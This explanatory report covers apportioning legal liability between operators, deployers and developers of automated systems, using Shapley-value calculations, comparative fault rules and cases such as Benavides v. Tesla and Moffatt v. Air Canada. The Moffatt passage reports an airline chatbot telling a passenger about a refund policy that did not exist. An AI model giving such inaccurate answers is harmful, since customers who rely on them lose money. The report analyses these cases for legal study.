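| What the operator's screen showed, and when | Giving fresh reviewers the same display and establishing the order of events |
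| The operator's actions, telephone calls and any first judgement | Checking whether a call took place and whether the output changed the operator's mind |
| The rules, training and workload on the day | Separating the operator's lapse from the deployer's |

Organisations tend to document human oversight poorly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer was, what they had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention and where they could escalate a problem.

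The EU's AI Act will require some logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the Act's requirements and still lack the full input or the operator's actions, which would make a replay impossible.

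The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers, the Act's term for developers.

None of these duties applied on 5 December 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the part of the Act that contains the logging duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.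 One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

The payment model would probably fall outside these rules even then, because Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. The client and the processor would have to rely on contracts, financial regulation and the companies' own habits. Six months would also be a short time to keep the evidence, since English law usually allows six years to bring a claim in contract or negligence. A processor that wants to run both swap tests should require the developer to keep every released version of the model for at least six years.

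## How can responsibility be divided into shares?

A replay can show that the false entry, the weak model and the skipped call-back all contributed to the client's loss, but someone still has to divide the $900,000 among them. Three different methods are called "proportional". A share of causal contribution reflects how much the outcome depended on each party's lapse. A share of fault also reflects how badly each party behaved. Damages scaled to the probability of causation apply when it is uncertain whether the defendant caused the loss at all.

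### Shares of fault

Under comparative fault, a court or jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury assigned 33% of the blame for a fatal crash to Tesla and 67% to the driver. A claimant who was partly at fault loses a percentage of the damages equal to their share of the blame.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the American rules with a loss of $100,000. A victim who was 1% at fault recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under the American version of contributory negligence. A common compromise bars recovery only when the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Under a 50% bar, the processor claiming its $900,000 from the developer would recover $459,000 if it was 49% at fault and nothing if it was 50% at fault.

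English and Scottish courts have no such threshold. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 requires them to reduce damages by whatever is "just and equitable", given the claimant's share in the responsibility. The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) explains that judges consider blameworthiness and "causative potency", meaning how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the damage. Scotland's Court of Session (2022) reviewed a ruling in which the judge had weighed the same two factors to divide responsibility between two defendants.

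In *Jackson*, a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car. The driver was doing about 50 mph and had ignored the possibility that a child might cross. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, and the first appeal court put 70% on her. According to the case summary *Child not entirely free of responsibility*, the Supreme Court then reduced her share to 50% by three votes to two. Her compensation rose from a tenth of her loss to half on the same facts.

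Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, did not think any court could prove such a figure correct. The driver had broken a duty to the girl, while she had failed to look after herself, and these faults can't be measured on the same scale. He called apportionment "a somewhat rough and ready exercise", which is why judges prefer round numbers.

He also recalled a 1953 case that resembles the operator's lapse. An employer told two miners to bring down a dangerous roof and not to work under it until they had. They gave up trying, and one of them went to work under the roof, which fell and killed him. The House of Lords raised the dead miner's share of responsibility from 50% to 80%, partly because his act had contributed much more immediately to his death. In a dispute with the processor, the developer could argue that, like the miner, the operator broke a clear safety rule at the last moment.

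### Who pays when one party cannot?

How much a victim can collect from each defendant depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages of fault. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, while under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 in damages from the rich defendant. Some American states apply this rule only to a defendant with most of the fault.

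Suppose the client could sue both companies, a court put 60% of the fault on the processor and 40% on the developer, and the processor went bankrupt. The client would recover $360,000 under several liability and the full $900,000 under joint and several liability. In the second case, the developer would also have to pay the processor's share.

Nguyen and colleagues report that a rule Colorado passed in 2026 divides responsibility between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced.

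Courts also set shares when one defendant claims a contribution from another. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes an English example, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. An employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

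The Court of Appeal valued the original injury at £53,945 and the amputation at £112,008. Only the bank had caused the original injury, so it bore that part alone. Both had contributed to the amputation, and the court held the bank 25% responsible for it and the trust 75%. The bank's final share was about £81,900, and the trust's about £84,000.

The American Law Institute recommends the same two steps in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A court first separates any part of the damage that only some of the parties caused, and then divides each remaining part by responsibility. In the payment case, there is no part to separate in the first step, because the client lost all the money in one transfer.

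### Damages by probability

A court could set damages by multiplying the loss by the probability of necessity, instead of treating causation as all or nothing. In the payment case, that probability is 44% when the alternative is having no model, so the client would receive $393,750 instead of nothing.

When the same model causes many losses, there is a good argument for dividing responsibility by the probability that it caused each one. Of 80 clients who lose money after a wrong clearance, 35 would have kept it without any model, but nobody can tell which ones. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the developer would pay nobody, because each client would more likely than not have lost the money anyway. If it paid each client 44% of their loss, it would pay the right total, although every individual client would receive the wrong amount.

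Courts have accepted the idea only in narrow areas. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, claim from manufacturers according to market share, because they could not show which company had made the pills. In 2006 the House of Lords divided asbestos liability by exposure, but within months Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and let victims claim in full from any responsible employer. English courts also award damages for a lost chance in some financial cases, such as when a solicitor's mistake deprives a client of the chance to negotiate a better deal. In 2005 the House of Lords refused to do the same for a patient whose doctor diagnosed the cancer late.

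In his foreword to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, the economist Bruno Deffains points out that when only one of two suspects caused the harm, dividing liability between them makes the innocent one pay something and the guilty one pay too little. Using probabilities instead of equal shares reduces this error but does not remove it.

Probabilities of causation also cannot divide a loss among several known causes because they do not have to add up to 100%, and neither do the but-for percentages. Charging for each failure in the payment case at its full probability would give the client $2,565,000.

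### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids this by construction. It imagines the parties joining a group one at a time and gives each one credit for what it adds on arrival. Since the result depends on who arrives first, it averages over every possible order. For a party i among n parties, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v is the group's worth. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

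Ferey and Dehez defend the Shapley value for legal use with a theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young. He proved that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, parties that make the same difference to every group pay the same, and a party's payment does not fall if its contributions do not fall. Economists have also proposed it for real disputes. Napel and Welter (2022) do so in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, for companies that illegally fixed prices together.

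In the payment case, a group's worth is how much less likely the loss would have been if its members had acted properly and everyone else had behaved as they did. The data counts as acting properly if the record is correct, and the model does if it was built carefully.

| Who acts properly | Probability of the loss | Worth of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0 |
| Data | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Model | 0.05 | 0.75 |
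| Operator | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Data and model | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Data and operator | 0 | 0.80 |
| Model and operator | 0 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0 | 0.80 |

Correcting either the data or the model is enough to produce a flag, so correcting both achieves no more. The three parties can be put in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Data adds | Model adds | Operator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, model, operator | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
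| Data, operator, model | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Model, data, operator | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Model, operator, data | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Operator, data, model | 0.02 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Operator, model, data | 0 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.293 |
| Share of 0.80 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 36.7% |
| Share of $900,000 | $285,000 | $285,000 | $330,000 |

Dividing the risk by which failures each part required gives the same result. A risk of 0.05 remains even if the data and the model are right, so the operator bears it alone. A risk of 0.02 remains even if the operator calls back, so the data and the model share it. The other 0.73 required all three failures, so each party bears a third of it. The operator bears a slightly larger share overall because a call-back is the more reliable safeguard.

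The method also distinguishes between causes in the version with the manager's standing waiver, where all three had the same degree of responsibility. The waiver's Shapley share is two thirds, because nothing could have prevented the loss unless the waiver was withdrawn. The false record and the weak model get a sixth each. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the method more generally to harms that had more causes than were necessary to produce them.

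### Who counts as a party?

The processor controls both the data and the operator, so one could count them as a single party. The probability of the loss falls by the full 0.80 if the processor acts properly, and by 0.75 if only the model does. There are now two orders in which to count the parties. If the processor comes first, it adds 0.80 and the model adds nothing. If the model comes first, it adds 0.75 and the processor adds 0.05. The model's average is 0.375, or 46.9% of the total, so its share is $421,875 and the processor's is $478,125.

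The developer owes $136,875 more, even though the events have not changed. Most of the risk required every listed party to fail, so the method divides it almost equally among them. The model's share of that risk is about a third when three parties are listed and about half when two are.

Other lists also change the figure. The processor's lawyers could split the developer's work into training and testing, if doing either one properly would have produced a flag. The developer's lawyers could add the fraudster to the list, since there would have been no loss without the fraudster.

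| Parties on the list | Developer's share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data, model, operator, fraudster | 23.6% | about $212,800 |
| Data, model, operator | 31.7% | $285,000 |
| Processor, model | 46.9% | $421,875 |
| Data, training, testing, operator | 47.3% | $425,625 |

Adding the fraudster also creates a share of about $241,000 that nobody is likely to collect. Under several liability, the client would bear it.

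The data could be merged with the operator because one company answers for both, and the developer should not pay less because its customer made two mistakes instead of one. But the data would clearly count separately if an outside registry had kept the record, so merging gives the processor a discount of $136,875 for having made both mistakes itself. The Shapley formula cannot settle this, so whoever draws up the list should do so before seeing the results and give a reason for it. An expert who reports only one version has made a choice that may affect the shares more than all the measurements do.

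### From car crashes to clinicians

Researchers have used the same method to investigate accidents. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined each agent's degree of responsibility for a safety violation involving several interacting agents, such as vehicles on a road. The agents' degrees always add up to 1, unlike those in Chockler and Halpern's measure of the same name.

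The calculation starts from a record of the crash. For each moment, it computes the probability of a crash if some of the vehicles took the safest available action, the others repeated their recorded actions, and everyone drove safely afterwards. It then adds up these probabilities over all moments and uses the Shapley value to divide the differences among the vehicles.

Niu and colleagues used American government records to rebuild three crashes in a driving simulator. Their measure assigned all the responsibility to a car that hit a pedestrian and none to a car driving alongside it. The pedestrian was not on the list of agents and so could not receive a share. In the second crash, a car that left a petrol station and collided with a truck while merging onto a highway also received all the responsibility. In the third, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, and each received half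 because either could have avoided the crash by stopping. A court would also ask who had right of way, but Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and social norms.

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a setting closer to a mixed decision pipeline. An AI repeatedly recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override each recommendation. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of success. Part of that benefit would have come from the patient's improved condition, and part from the different decisions that the AI and the clinician would have made afterwards. They use the Shapley value to divide this second part between the AI and the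 clinician.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use this to limit blame to what someone could foresee. If the clinician should have known how the treatment would affect the patient but could not have predicted the AI's later recommendations, the clinician's blame falls from 100% to 73.5%.

The clinician was a computer model, however, and Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that real situations often violate the assumptions behind such calculations. Like Douer and Meyer's ratio, their method can reward uncritical trust. As the simulated clinician's trust in the AI increased, the method assigned the clinician a smaller share of the effect of later decisions, reaching zero at complete trust. The payment calculation avoids this by comparing the operator's conduct with the required call-back instead of with the operator's habits.

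*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the approach to agents that choose their actions at random and whose actions may fail, but its main example again involves no human. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second 40%. They would still have crashed 12% of the time if both had braked, so the cars' combined share of responsibility for the crash is 0.88, with 0.64 assigned to the first car and 0.24 to the second.

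### Contribution without fault

The two cars made the same bad choice, yet the one with the better chance of stopping receives nearly three times as much responsibility. This makes sense as a measure of lost opportunities to prevent the crash, but it is an odd measure of fault, since a car's owner could reduce its share of future crashes by fitting worse brakes. This problem is a sharper version of the objection from Qi and colleagues that the Shapley value assigns blame to whoever contributes most. Mu and Najib do not present their measure as an account of moral responsibility.

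One reply is to include fault in the worth of each group. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, calculate how much a group believed, or should have believed, it could reduce the chance of harm, then lower the result if doing so would have been costly. They imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so he believes his own restraint would change nothing. Each fisherman has almost no blame individually, but the group has a lot if its members could easily have coordinated, and the Shapley value divides that blame among them. In the payment case, this approach would increase the operator's share if a telephone call was much cheaper than building a better model, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give cost.

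Ferey and Dehez's simpler reply is to replace the equal splits with weights for fault. The Court of Appeal's 25% and 75% in *Webb* are weights of this kind. Suppose a court gives the data a weight of 20%, the model 30% and the operator 50%. The weighted Shapley shares are then 19%, 29% and 52%, or about $173,000, $260,000 and $467,000.

Those shares are almost the same as the weights, so anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal. Ferey and Dehez use causation to set limits on each share. A party should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone, and at most what it added to the damage the others would have caused. In the payment case, the developer could therefore pay anything from nothing to $843,750. The calculation matters more when, as in *Webb*, one party did not contribute to some of the damage. When nearly all of the loss required every failure, the division has to depend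 mostly on fault.

### How exact are the shares?

A figure such as $421,875 is far more precise than the evidence behind it. Suppose the loss rates after a clearance and after a flag are only as certain as in the imagined test with fresh reviewers, and the other inputs stay the same. The model's share among three parties then lies between about 25% and 33%, or $226,000 and $300,000. That range is wide, but changing the list of parties produces a much wider one.

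Defenders of the method can answer that a judge's percentage has no firmer basis. Three courts put the girl's share in *Jackson* at 90%, 70% and 50%, although they did not disagree about what had happened. The inputs to a Shapley calculation are explicit, so an opponent can challenge the 0.05 or the decision to merge two parties. It is also easy to show uncertainty, as Shah's software does by attaching a confidence interval to each share. But a calculated figure may persuade people who would have questioned the same figure from a judge, because a judge's round number is plainly a judgement. An expert in the payment case could avoid this by reporting that the model's share is between a quarter and a third if the data and the operator count separately, and between 37% and 49% if they count as one.

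## How have courts divided losses between operators and machines?

Judges and juries have rarely had to put a percentage on an automated system's share of a loss. The fullest example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Florida case mentioned earlier. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and the driver 67%. Tesla was the developer and the driver was the operator. There was no separate deployer because the driver owned the car.

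### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but McGee still had to watch the road. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that type of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on.

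The driver had been on hold with an airline when he dropped his phone and reached down for it, Insurance Journal reported from the trial. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. About 66 seconds before impact, it had displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot switched off with another visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. After the trial, Tesla counted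 one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact.

In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had also collected 23 "strikeouts", each of which disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often restored it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. One of the strikeouts came on the same journey as the crash. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

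### Two explanations of one crash

Tesla blamed McGee alone. He admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up, and that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that no car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go.'"

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had been careless but argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged his carelessness, a legal claim based on automation bias. Their expert Mary Cummings thought McGee had expected the car to make up for his lapses. McGee told the jury that driving the car was entirely his responsibility, but that he had counted on Autopilot to back him up when he slipped and felt that "it failed me" in that respect.

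The plaintiffs alleged three design defects, as well as inadequate warnings. Each defect implies a different account of what should have happened.

| Alleged defect | What a better design would have changed | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | McGee would have had to steer for himself and would probably have paid more attention | He knew the road well and would have driven just as recklessly |
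| The car checked for hands on the wheel, and drivers could easily cancel a strikeout | A camera or a longer lockout would have made him watch the road | His hands were on the wheel, and the effect of a camera on him is guesswork |
| The car detected the Tahoe but did not brake | The car would have warned him or stopped | No car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash |

The braking claim was the easiest to test, because an investigator can repeat the driving conditions. Tesla put top-rated 2019 car models through a re-creation of the crash and reported that none avoided the collision. The plaintiffs objected that the test conditions differed too much from those of the crash, but their own experts would not say definitively that the emergency braking should have worked.

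The other two claims depended on whether McGee would have looked away if the car had not been steering itself, which nobody could test. A lasting lockout would have left him without Autopilot on Card Sound Road, as would a ban on using it there. Cummings conceded that she could not know whether he would still have been using his phone. The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee might have crashed anyway, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign.

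### Why the judge left causation to the jury

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial, arguing that no reasonable jury could find against it. Florida law required evidence that a defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing the injuries. Without such evidence, Bloom had to rule for Tesla.

In June 2025 Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs had enough evidence on the design claims to reach a jury. McGee's admissions did not make him the only cause, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. An injury can have several legal causes, and a defendant's conduct does not have to be the main one. She accepted that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have left his phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that he would have.

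This meant that McGee's recklessness was not automatically an intervening act that cleared Tesla, though this was not a finding that Autopilot had caused the crash. If a design is dangerous because it encourages drivers to stop watching, it is foreseeable that a driver will do so.

### From percentages to dollars

The eight jurors returned their verdict on 1 August 2025, after a three-week trial. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), they found that McGee's negligence and a defect in Autopilot were each a legal cause of the harm. They then divided the responsibility and valued the losses.

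| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

Tesla owed only its third of the compensatory damages, in line with the several liability described earlier. McGee's 67% came to $86.4 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs on confidential terms and was not a defendant. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have sought far more from Tesla.

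The percentages did not reduce the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone to punish it. These damages made up 82% of the judgment, so Tesla, with a third of the responsibility, owed nearly twice the victims' entire compensatory loss. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that the evidence put McGee's share "much closer to 100% than 67%". Bloom made her refusal public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

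### What the 33% measures

The 33% figure is the jury's judgement of how to divide responsibility between two parties who had each caused the harm, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. If the jurors had thought that probability was only 33%, they would have had to find for Tesla.

The jury's split also does not show how much of the physical outcome each party produced. If the crash needed both causes, a Shapley calculation would have assigned each party half. The jury assigned McGee more than half, presumably because his conduct seemed worse or more immediate, but jurors do not have to explain their percentages.

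The jury had to weigh two different kinds of failing, a driver's negligence and a car's defect. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's (2026) brief supporting Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires a defective product but no carelessness by its maker. To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla. Tesla's 33% share of the fault was therefore compatible with a very harsh view of the company.

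The maker's share is also a single number covering every theory the jury accepted, so it does not separate the choice of roads from the driver monitoring, the braking or the warnings. An engineer could not use it to decide which of these to fix, and another court could not assume that better monitoring would have reduced the maker's share.

The effect of Tesla's 33% share also depends on who is suing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so they had no fault of their own to reduce their damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla under the comparative fault rules explained earlier.

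### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and on 9 July 2026 several organisations filed briefs supporting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which a trade association of property and casualty insurers joined, disputes the finding of a defect. Under Florida law, courts judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The Chamber argues that geofencing (limiting a feature to certain roads), camera monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that a car that braked for more hazards would also brake for hazards that weren't there and might be hit from behind.

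The plaintiffs had answered part of this before trial. Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on suitable roads, a restriction known as geofencing, and in 2017 federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers add such limits. Tesla replied that no 2019 car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted. Both points can be true, but a design claim based on geofencing does not require a car with all the other features, so Tesla's point is weaker against that claim than against the braking claim.

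The Chamber also warns that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding more. This concern is serious for features that prevent more crashes than they encourage, but weaker for safeguards that restrict an existing feature to the conditions its maker designed it for.

The Washington Legal Foundation's brief deals only with punitive damages, which it argues are unavailable when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk and was not mainly responsible. It relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected punitive damages against Tesla on what the Foundation considers similar facts. Under the last condition, the driver's 67% share of the fault counts in Tesla's favor. Yet if a company knowingly sold a system that made drivers inattentive, nearly all the resulting crashes would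 involve a driver who deserved much of the blame.

The percentages also affect a dispute about Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is three times the compensatory damages. If the court applies the limit to the full $129 million, it is $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award would stand. Tripling only Tesla's share gives a limit of $127.7 million, which would reduce the whole judgment to about $170 million. Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the lower limit if the court does not throw out the verdict or the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Foundation argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's compensatory damages, which would reduce the whole judgment to about $85 million.

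Electrek also reports that Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 for violations that were "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Tesla had argued in August that evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in its last update, on 9 July 2026.

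### When jurors found no defect

Tesla had won two earlier California trials over Autopilot crashes. One, which ended in October 2023, was the first over a fatal crash linked to the system. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for steering a car off a highway. Tesla replied that the driver had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, so it did not have to decide what caused the crash or assign percentages of fault.

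Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been drinking and that the *Benavides* victims were outside the car. The plaintiffs' theories also differed. A claim that Autopilot malfunctioned fails if nobody can show that it did. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could argue that Autopilot was dangerous even when it worked as designed, because it weakened the supervision it relied on.

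A third case involved Walter Huang, who died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. The *Special Verdict Form* would have let jurors divide the fault between Tesla and others, including Caltrans, California's highway agency. Tesla settled just before trial for an undisclosed sum, so no jury decided causation. In *Benavides*, the jury divided all the responsibility between McGee and Tesla. Adding a road agency to that list could have reduced Tesla's percentage without any change in what Tesla had done, as with Shapley shares.

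### The safety driver in Tempe

Criminal courts do not apportion fault by percentage. After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, described earlier, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, so the plea did not require a court to decide what had caused the death. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, which avoided the same question in a civil case.

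The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

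Tempe fits this description only in part. The system's warning came far too late to be useful, but there was good reason to hold the driver responsible, because watching the road was the driver's whole job and police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The description better fits the treatment of the company's part, which no court examined. Tesla's defence in *Benavides* would similarly have placed all the responsibility on McGee, but the jury rejected it.

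### When nobody stands between the machine and the public

Some systems give their output directly to customers, so the company has no operator to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that the passenger could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered the airline, as deployer, to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

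The tribunal decided causation in the simple form that this type of claim requires, by accepting that the passenger had relied on the chatbot's answer. It did not divide the loss, and nobody asked it to decide whether the company that built the chatbot was also at fault.

In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 with a similar outcome. The court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. In Schneier's account, the dispute was about whose statements they were, not about what readers would have done without them.

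Schneier supports this outcome and would treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. He argues that if companies could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace employees, whose mistakes they do have to pay for, with AI. This is a good argument for making the deployer liable to the public, but not for any particular way of dividing the cost between the deployer and the developer afterwards.

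### Disputes over whether anyone looked

Other cases depend on whether an organisation's staff properly reviewed an output. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claim for breach of contract go ahead, because the insurer had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. On this theory, the insurer breached the contract by leaving out their review. The ruling did not decide causation, which would depend on whether a doctor who had reviewed the case properly would have continued the payments.

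In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that hiring software discriminated against him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that such timing could support the inference that no person made the decision. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling required her to decide whether the software kept anyone from getting a job.

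A human review can also add no independent information. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A security contractor had picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. The settlement did not determine how much of the error came from the software and how much from the police.

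### How far the cases point the same way

*Benavides* and *Moffatt* are the only two of these cases where a jury or tribunal found that an automated system's failing had caused a loss to a particular person. In both, the company lost after arguing that a human should have caught the problem. The company had also controlled what the human saw. Tesla designed the warnings and lockouts, and Air Canada put the chatbot and the correct policy on the same website. That control seems to weaken a company's claim that the user should have been more careful.

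Two cases from different legal systems cannot establish a rule, and an appeals court may yet overturn one of them. The cases that reach a verdict are also unrepresentative. Tesla has settled several Autopilot cases on confidential terms, so outsiders don't know what share of the loss it accepted. *Benavides* shows how one jury divided the loss on one set of facts, whereas experiments with mock juries can present the same facts to many people.

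Tesla's 33% share should not be copied from one case to another. In the $900,000 payment fraud, it would make the developer's part $297,000. The client resembles the *Benavides* plaintiffs because it did nothing wrong, and the processor's operator resembles McGee because both ignored a rule they knew. But Tesla could have made its car refuse to run Autopilot for a driver with 23 strikeouts, while in the payment case the processor was the one that could have blocked every release until somebody recorded a call. Unless the developer also supplied the software that released the money, it had less power than Tesla to prevent the operator's lapse, so a court would have a reason to give it a smaller share.

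## How do jurors and other lay people assign blame?

Researchers study blame by giving groups of people the same short story, called a vignette, with a single detail changed between groups. Most mock-jury experiments on AI concern doctors. The mock jurors usually judge whether the doctor took enough care, which is a question about fault rather than cause.

### When the AI flagged what the radiologist missed

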